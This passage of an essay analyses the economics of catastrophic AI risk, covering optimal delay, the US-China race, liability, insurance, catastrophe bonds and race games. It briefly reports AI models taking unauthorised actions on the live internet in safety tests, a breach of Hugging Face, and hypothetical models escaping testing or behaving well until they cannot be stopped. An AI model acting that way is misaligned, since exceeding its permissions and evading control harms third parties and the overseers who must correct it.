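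The stopping point depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

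His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, taken when society adopts AI. The AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
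| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar result for extinction risk that builds up as consumption grows. Longer life can justify more risk, because a lower death rate can offset the effect of a higher extinction risk on a person's chance of being alive next year. The strongest case for accepting danger from AI therefore rests on its potential medical benefits.

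These figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it. Jones points out that waiting may be better if safety work can reduce the risk in the meantime. Adding a one-year delay to his second model gives a rough estimate of how much the risk must fall to justify waiting. With γ at 2, an initial extinction risk of 5% and a halved death rate, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 4.4%. Without the medical benefit, a reduction of about 0.1 percentage points is enough. An August 2025 correction to *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post that extends Jones's work, also finds that a pause is best in some cases.

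Waiting could do more or less harm than this. It would do less if cures took many years to reach patients or mostly helped old people, who have fewer years left to gain. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would consider extinction worse. But giving future generations more weight pushes the acceptable risk above 90% when AI halves the death rate, because they would live longer too.

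### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also reveal whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some industries that have switched can't go back. A planner who moves gradually gets some of the benefits while finding out how safe the technology is.

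In their example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the affected industries could not switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

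In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement increases the harm from being locked in. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption, though still not all at once.

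In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each industry. A uniform tax is simpler but can't change the order in which industries adopt. That order may be wrong because harmful uses can be profitable. Spreading disinformation, for instance, could make money for a social media company and be disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most hazardous industries from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe, while letting others adopt it.

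Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports slower use of AI more than slower development. In their model, the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, and people learn about its danger over time even if nobody adopts it. They accept that early use might teach people how to use the technology safely, which would favour some experimentation. The model is also of little use for assessing a system that could escape during testing, before any industry had adopted it.

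The three papers differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens during a delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the world remains exposed to existing dangers. Jones assumes people miss out on wealth and longer lives but are otherwise safe. Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns something that could prevent an irreversible mistake. All three could happen during a real delay.

### A rival that keeps going

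In September 2026, as leading developers called for a slower pace, Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China were to pull ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters." Someone who fully accepts the danger can still make this argument. If American developers stopped and Chinese developers continued, the world would face much the same systems somewhat later, and Americans would have less say over how they worked.

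The argument's strength depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% but raise the chance that China takes the lead by 10 percentage points. Slowing down would be worthwhile if a Chinese lead were less than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship might think a Chinese lead would be worse than that. But if the catastrophe is extinction, Bessent's claim that nothing else matters is hard to defend, because Americans would die whichever country built the system.

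A country with a lead can also use part of it to improve safety without falling behind, and Amodei limited his proposal in this way. Rules that require testing or better security might delay development by weeks, and better security would make it harder for a rival to steal a model. Bessent's argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against safety rules in general.

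The American government has not ruled out cooperation either. In November, Bessent described a planned dialogue with China on "superintelligence" that would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But in September, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

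### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

Safety rules can also protect large companies from competition. Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever a firm's size. A $50 million testing programme would take 0.25% of a $20 billion profit but half of a $100 million one. If the rules also copy what the leading company already does, only its rivals have to spend much to comply.

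People with very different politics suspect this is happening. David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, made the charge against OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry who wants tougher enforcement, makes it too. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does the kind of testing and auditing it wants the law to require. He also observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public."

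Karpf is particularly doubtful about placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and the government can impose large fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such backing. They would work beside engineers who earn far more, and many might hope the company would hire them. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

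His objections are a reason to keep companies from writing their own rules, and he favours more government oversight. Legislators could exempt small developers, pay evaluators from public funds and give them legal powers. The lobbying record also complicates the charge. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that expected those audits to shut out its competitors would have had reason to support them, though it could still welcome weaker rules it had helped write.

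Protecting incumbents would help safety in one way, since firms with fewer competitors would be under less pressure to rush. The drawbacks would be much the same as those Miller accepted when he proposed letting AI companies collude.

### The facts on which the two sides part

The two sides could agree on all of this economics and still disagree about how much a delay would achieve. Suppose that transformative AI would halve the death rate and remove every other threat to human survival. On the figures used above, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by at least roughly two-thirds of a percentage point. If the risk is 5%, safety researchers would have to eliminate about an eighth of it in that year, but if the risk is 0.5%, eliminating all of it would not be enough.

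A delay is easier to justify if the medical benefits would arrive slowly anyway, and harder if a rival would use the time to catch up. Amodei thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger in an extra year or two, while Bessent thinks China would use the time to pull ahead. Nobody has yet measured how much a year of research would reduce the danger, or how much of an American lead would remain afterward.

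## The case for making developers pay through liability and insurance

If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, officials would not need to know how much a year's delay is worth. Each developer would weigh the profit from an early release against the damages it might owe, and decide how much testing to do. Developers are better placed to make this decision because they know more about their own models than regulators do. The release of a safe model would also not be delayed because another company's model was dangerous. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also hope that liability for rare disasters would stop reckless companies from outcompeting careful ones.

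The main difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Most proposals in this field are meant to get around that limit.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents in American law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. This is hard with a frontier model because most of the evidence is inside the company, and a court that looks to industry practice to decide what care is reasonable may find that every developer was rushing. A developer that took all reasonable precautions also owes nothing for harm from the risk that remains, so it has no financial reason to consider that risk, even if it is a 1% chance of disaster. Economists distinguish the level of care, such as how carefully people drive, from the level of activity, such as how many miles they drive, and negligence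 mainly affects care.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting and other abnormally dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat frontier AI the same way. The developer would then have to account for the risk that remains after it has taken precautions. Victims would still need to prove that the developer's model caused their losses, which could be difficult if a terrorist had used several companies' models to design a pathogen.

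### Why full liability is not enough

Suppose the developer in the earlier example is strictly liable for the whole $10 trillion. It is worth $500 billion, so a disaster would bankrupt it and its victims would recover five cents for every dollar they lost. At a 1% risk, its expected loss is still $5 billion, which is less than its $20 billion gain, so it goes ahead.

This is the judgment-proof problem. If p is the chance of disaster and L is the most the developer can lose, in billions of dollars, it holds back only when pL is greater than 20:

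| Most the developer can lose | Expected payment at a 1% risk | Risk above which it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | 4% |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | 1% |
| $4 trillion | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | 0.2% |

Release leaves society worse off at any risk above 0.5%, but a fully liable developer goes ahead at risks of up to 4%. It would stop at 0.5% if it had $4 trillion at stake, but with the full $10 trillion at stake it would be too cautious, as it was under Pigou's fee.

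Liability may not even be the reason for the 4% threshold. If the disaster would destroy the company anyway, its owners already stand to lose their $500 billion, and a court could take nothing more from them.

A developer's market value also overstates what victims could collect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. Much of the rest of an AI company's value depends on customers and staff, who might leave after a disaster.

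There is good evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found this effect. In theory, a firm close to bankruptcy might instead spend too much on safety, since the money would otherwise go to its victims, but Trout notes that this matters little when the disaster is very unlikely.

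### Punitive damages for near misses

A court can't collect $10 trillion after a catastrophe, but it might collect a large sum after a smaller accident with the same cause. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in such cases, so that the developer pays for risking a catastrophe as well as for the harm it caused.

Suppose a release with a 1% chance of disaster also has a 20% chance of a smaller accident. A $500 billion award after the smaller accident would have an expected cost of $100 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster. If the smaller accident had only a 2% chance, the award's expected cost would be $10 billion. Adding the developer's $5 billion expected loss from a disaster would bring the total to $15 billion, which is less than its $20 billion profit. Weil's method therefore works best when smaller accidents are much more common than disasters.

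The CSIS think-tank report *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes several incidents from the summer of 2026 besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of one set of 122 safety tests. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help defend the wider community, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote. Under Weil's proposal, a court could have ordered OpenAI to pay far more than the small damage it caused.

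American law would have to change a good deal first. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the breach had cost Hugging Face $10 million, that guideline would limit the punitive award to less than $100 million.

Large awards would also encourage developers to conceal near misses. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents modelled on the American system for aviation, in which pilots and controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year because they get confidentiality and some protection from penalties. Weil's proposal would make honest reports much more expensive. A legislature could require disclosure, as Illinois did in July 2026 when it gave frontier developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, but the legislature would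 still need a way to find unreported incidents.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a developer pay for a possible disaster in advance. The insurer charges a premium for the risk, which the developer owes whether or not anything goes wrong. If the insurer can see how the developer works, it can charge less for a thoroughly tested model or refuse to cover an untested one. The research institute LawAI points out that insurers have commercial reasons to reduce risk, since lower risk means cheaper premiums, more customers and fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, have offered safety training and installed devices that record how people drive.

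The insurance has to be compulsory. If a company causes $10 trillion in damage but can lose only $500 billion, its victims bear the other $9.5 trillion, so the company gains little by paying to insure that part.

Insurance can also increase risk through moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. A developer whose premium didn't depend on how much it tested would have less reason to test than an uninsured one. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He expects the greatest benefit for rare disasters that harm people who aren't customers. Customers can put some pressure on a company to make its product safe for them, but other people can't. One of his examples, written before the breach of Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several serious cybercrimes before anyone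 shuts it down.

Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved outcomes in oil and gas drilling. Car insurers jointly fund research on vehicle safety and publish crash ratings, which millions of individual drivers would find much harder to organise. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. According to a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as described by CSIS, insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, made shallow demands on customers' security, and may have financed more attacks by routinely reimbursing ransom payments.

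A general requirement for AI companies to buy insurance could therefore accomplish very little. Trout proposes a narrower one that covers only catastrophic risks from a few leading developers. He wants a single specialist insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own together. It would have no competitors to undercut, and it could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. He would bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which CSIS calls "a balance sheet partition" because they bring in little outside money.

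The larger problem is that too little insurance is available. The developer in the example would hold back at a 0.5% risk only if it had $3.5 trillion of cover in addition to its own $500 billion. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, less than a ten-thousandth of that $3.5 trillion. A year later, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A smaller policy could still be useful if the insurer inspected the developer closely, but the premium alone would not deter a release worth $20 billion.

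### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers were unwilling to cover nuclear power stations on their own in the 1950s, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the Act, the operator of each large nuclear plant has had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance since 2024. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. There are roughly 95 reactors, so these two main layers of coverage would provide about $16 billion.

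Operators owe nothing beyond that. If damages are higher, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and do what it thinks necessary to compensate the public, but it sets aside no money for this. Congress recently extended the arrangement to 2065.

Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to buy liability insurance, as nuclear plant operators must. A July 2026 industry report, co-written by people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a similar scheme for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and a shared pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS likes the layered design because companies lose their own money before taxpayers do.

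A pool of that size would pay for many accidents, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of a $10 trillion loss. If such a loss has a 1% chance of happening, even a $30 billion pool has an expected cost of only $300 million. The Price-Anderson Act also caps operators' liability at $16 billion, which makes them judgment-proof by law for losses above that amount.

CSIS gives other reasons why the nuclear model may not transfer easily to AI. American reactors are in known places under one federal regulator, and an accident at one does most of its damage nearby. One faulty AI model could harm thousands of companies in different industries at once, and lawyers might spend years arguing whether their losses counted as a single event. The drafters of an AI law would have to define in advance what counts as one event.

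The nuclear case also does little to support the idea that liability can replace regulation. The insurance scheme sets out who pays after an accident, but every American reactor still needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run and is subject to its inspections.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes extending the second layer of the nuclear scheme to AI. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated riskiness, based on measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

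Suppose there are four other developers, each also worth $500 billion. At a 1% risk, the first developer's release would cost each of them an expected $5 billion, or $20 billion in total. The first developer expects a net gain of $15 billion from the release. Its rivals could therefore pay it between $15 billion and $20 billion to wait, and all five would be better off. Coase described this kind of bargain, which is much more practical among five companies than among 8 billion people. If the five always reached such a deal, the industry would hold back at any risk above 0.8%, far closer to society's threshold than the 4% at which one developer would stop on its own.

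Developers could also agree to share safety research or submit to common audits. Friedman suggests that the law might explicitly exempt such agreements from competition rules, and notes that large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients.

One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is to require the developer to spend everything it has before its rivals contribute. He acknowledges that this could bankrupt a company whose safety researchers were close to an important discovery, so he also considers having rivals contribute earlier, in the form of loans. He thinks any remaining carelessness would give rivals a stronger reason to watch one another.

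Two weaknesses of the scheme are harder to fix. Rivals benefit when a competitor waits, whether or not its model is dangerous, so they might use a safety agreement to delay a safe model. And if a catastrophe were serious enough to trigger the scheme, the value of every AI company would probably collapse just when the survivors had to pay, whereas the calculation above assumes that each survivor would still be worth $500 billion.

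### The state as insurer

A government could avoid the shortage of private money by insuring developers itself. It would require every developer to buy an indemnity, for a fee based on experts' estimates of how dangerous the developer's models were. In the example, the fee would be $100 billion, the same as Pigou's tax. The fee would discourage the release even if the government could never pay such a claim, because the developer would have to pay the fee before releasing the model.

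The experts would include people from the companies, who know the most and have the strongest reason to understate the danger. One suggested remedy is the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each expert can expect to do best by answering honestly.

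The government could use the fees to support safety research that several developers want. Under quadratic financing, it would set a project's total funding by taking the square root of each developer's contribution, adding the roots together and squaring the sum. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the whole $4 million. This rewards work that is useful to the whole industry.

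The fee can be no more accurate than the risk estimates behind it. If the experts mistook a 1% risk for a 0.1% risk, the fee would be too low to stop the release. The survey method encourages honesty, but honest experts can still make the same mistake, and they would rarely find out. Companies would also have a strong incentive to lobby for a low figure.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already sell some of their risk from hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors interest each year. If a defined disaster happened, the investors would lose their money and it would go towards paying for the damage. Because the money would be set aside in advance, victims would not have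 to depend on the developer's solvency.

The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand another 8–12%, four to six times the expected loss, for taking an unfamiliar risk. Each year, a developer would then pay 10–14% of the sum covered. If five leading developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. According to AI Frontiers, the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

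Even $5 billion would cover only 0.05% of the $10 trillion loss, and an annual payment of $10 million would hardly affect a $20 billion decision. The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. Companies would have to accept audits, and each would pay more if an independent index rated its safety practices poorly. Outsiders could then compare what investors charged different developers. But the price would reflect investors' dislike of uncertainty as well as the danger, and the proposed charge is five to seven times the expected loss.

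The event that releases the money is also hard to define. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would be quicker, but it might happen without causing a catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Investors would have another reason to hesitate, because an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of their technology shares too.

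### What insurers and legislators did in 2025 and 2026

While researchers were suggesting ways to insure AI, many insurers were excluding it from policies they already sold. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest stops a company's general liability policy from covering bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

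Insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. By September, thousands of policies carried the standard exclusion, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven accusation could leave a company without cover.

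Insurers are understandably wary of covering AI because they can't see how their customers use it and have little record of past losses. They also worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurance normally works because most customers don't have accidents at the same time.

The exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI, and they don't cancel anyone's liability. A retailer whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may have to pay the victim itself. It may not be able to recover the money from the developer, because OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the previous twelve months' fees. Worried customers might then demand safer products, but they would care mostly about harms they could be sued for. Such a contract doesn't limit claims from people who never signed it.

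Some experts expect the AI insurance market to recover. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. New specialist insurers already offer up to $50 million of cover per customer. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, thinks insurers can handle AI as they have handled earlier new risks (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). Cyber insurance developed in a similar way, as insurers first excluded cyber risks and later sold separate policies for them, but this took about 20 years.

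Legislators did little to increase developers' liability. The European Union extended its product liability rules to software and AI in 2024, but CSIS notes that the original rules had produced few successful claims since 1985. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

In the United States, several measures would reduce liability for companies that submit to outside checks. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to license up to five independent organisations that verify AI systems. Companies can volunteer for checks from July 2027, and passing will count as evidence in their favour if somebody sues. A bill in Ohio, still in committee in August, would go further and presume that a verified company was not liable for the harms covered by the check. A draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to have such checks every six months, with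 fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, less than 2% of the $20 billion profit in the example.

These checks could give insurers information they badly need. CSIS supports them, although its report received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The bills address part of this problem by licensing verifiers and, in Connecticut and Ohio, forbidding their staff to own shares in the companies they check. But a verifier would still risk losing a client by writing a strict report. If the check also protects the developer from lawsuits, a careless check leaves victims worse off than no check.

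### Losses that a price can and cannot cover

Liability and insurance work best for accidents that victims can trace to a developer and whose damages the developer can afford to pay. The breach of Hugging Face is a good example, and a power cut caused by a faulty AI system could be another. A $500 billion company might even be able to pay for the loss of hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei fears from a runaway group of agents, and it would then have reason to take the whole loss into account.

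Deliberate misuse is harder to address through liability and insurance. Premiums will not deter a terrorist, and the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. A court could still hold a developer liable for weak safeguards if it could link the developer's model to the attack.

Court judgments and shared liability would be useless after extinction because nobody would be left to sue, pay or collect, and markets would not price the risk properly beforehand. Insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, and they would pay none if everyone were dead. Investors in catastrophe bonds would lose everything whether or not they had bought the bonds, so they would not charge for the risk either. If a tenth of the 1% risk in the example were a risk of extinction, insurers and investors would charge only for the other nine-tenths.

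AI Frontiers argues that its bonds would make extinction less likely anyway, because the same safety practices prevent smaller disasters. This is plausible for ordinary precautions such as better security, but less convincing for a system that behaves well until people can no longer stop it.

A government fee or a punitive award could cover the risk of extinction, since officials or judges would set the amount while everyone was still alive. But at $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. At six in a million, the expected cost exceeds the developer's $20 billion profit. Surveys of experts are too imprecise to distinguish those two risks, and many of the experts think the true risk is thousands of times higher. Officials who set such a fee would in practice be deciding whether the developer could release its model,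 a decision that liability was supposed to spare them.

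## Whether firms would still race if a disaster would ruin them too

Officials could leave the decision to developers if fear of their own ruin made developers careful enough. Matthew Barnett doubted that rational, fully informed developers would race towards a disaster that would destroy them too. But the developer in the running example stands to lose only an expected $5 billion, a quarter of what it gains from early release. That loss may also be less of a reason to wait if a rival is about to release a similar model with the same flaw, because the rival's model could cause the same disaster even if the developer waits.

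A firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Two simple games illustrate most of the disagreement about whether firms would then race.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Suppose two firms each decide whether to pace or race. The table gives one firm's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other firm's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, rival paces | Prisoner's dilemma, rival races | Stag hunt, rival paces | Stag hunt, rival races |
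|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Firm races | 12 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns 2 more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both firms race and get 4 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had paced. A promise to pace doesn't help, even if everyone believes it, because a firm certain that its rival will pace still earns 12 by racing rather than 10 by pacing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine of 3 for racing. A racer would then get 9 against a pacing rival and 1 against a racing one, which is worse than pacing in both cases.

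In the stag hunt, disaster is more likely, so a lone racer gets only 8. (The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but can catch a stag only together.) Each firm now does best by matching its rival, so both firms pacing and both firms racing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, a firm should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. Each firm mainly needs assurance that its rival will pace, such as credible evidence of what the rival is doing.

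The fine would work in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, but assurance alone fails in the latter. That is a reason to prefer enforcement when nobody is sure which game the firms are playing.

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows how the answer depends on the chance of disaster. Let W be the gain from winning the race, D the loss in a disaster and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds the AI, everyone gets zero. Someone who builds it alone expects

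(1 − q)W − qD,

which is negative once q is greater than W/(W + D). Above that point the game is a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. The developer in the running example has $20 billion to gain and $500 billion to lose, which puts the crossover at about 4%. At a 1% risk it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance about its rivals would not stop it.

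The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster, so holding back while a rival builds achieves nothing. Its author concedes in a reply to a reader that the result changes if the loser's AI is dangerous too. Holding back could then be best even against a rival that races. Another reader observed that fast progress might determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives far longer. Such a leader has a larger W, so restraint looks attractive only at a higher risk of disaster.

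*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects to treating the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Each firm in the table takes its rival's choice as given, so it compares 12 with 10. But if its own racing would provoke the rival to race, it should compare 4 with 10.

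One firm's racing takes time to provoke the other, and real developers choose repeatedly whether to race. Suppose the firms in the prisoner's dilemma choose once a year, and once either has raced, the other will race in every later year. A firm that races first then gains an extra 2 that year and loses 6 in every later year. It does better to keep pacing if it values next year's payoff at more than a quarter of this year's. But the threat of retaliation works only if each firm can see what the other has done and the first year of racing doesn't end in disaster.

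### Buying speed with safety

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

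Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other. This may be because a team that knows it is level with a rival knows a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team without that information may hope it is comfortably ahead. The model can't show whether teams would use the same information to slow down together, because each team chooses only once.

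*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

In their model, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to benefit if the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would hit firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

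Suppose two firms could build AGI. It is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, but there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each firm 200. The winner's expected value is therefore −50. A firm that stays out while its rival builds expects −100. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects −75, so it joins. If both stayed out, each would get zero, and neither would want to build alone for an expected −50. The firms are in a stag hunt, and when both race they are in the bad equilibrium.

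The model also implies that limiting computing power could do harm when there are few firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical market size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda favours both restricting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which puts regulators in the uncomfortable position of helping incumbents.

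Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find some value in commitment. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will spend more on safety and move more slowly, the rivals should slow down too. An interest in slowing down together would also explain why firms ask for rules that bind them all.

### Tan's suicide region

David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who are close to releasing AGI. Releasing it costs I, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the player who released it wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

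first to release: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large the disaster would be.

Suppose that release costs $10 billion, that the system is 90% likely to be safe and that a disaster would cost each player $500 billion. Being first beats being second if the prize is worth more than about $11 billion, but release has a positive expected value for the player only if the prize is worth more than about $67 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In it, players release a system that they expect to leave them worse off than if nobody had released one. A worse disaster makes the region larger, because it raises the upper limit and does not change the lower one.

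A player that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, releasing first cuts the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth $50 billion to it. That exceeds the $10 billion cost of release, so the player would release its system even if it had no commercial value. The players most afraid of a disaster can therefore have the strongest reason to release first.

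Tan suggests making a player who releases an unsafe system liable for 2D, or $1 trillion in this example. The rival doesn't face this payment, so it doesn't cancel out. Players would then wait until the prize was worth about $122 billion, when the expected gain covers both players' expected losses. Having the winner give the loser about 45% of the prize would have the same effect by making second place more attractive.

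Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral of 2D for a global catastrophe, and recommends posting as much as is feasible. Even 2D covers only the two racers' losses. If outsiders stood to lose another $10 trillion, as in the running example, the liability would have to be $11 trillion.

But the required sum may be smaller under the rule that Tan describes in words. The player would post money in advance and forfeit it for releasing a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. In the equations, the player pays the liability only if the system turns out to be unsafe. A forfeit that the player is certain to pay needs to equal only the expected harm, which is $100 billion for the two racers in this example. This is effectively a Pigouvian fee, and someone would still have to estimate the risk to set it.

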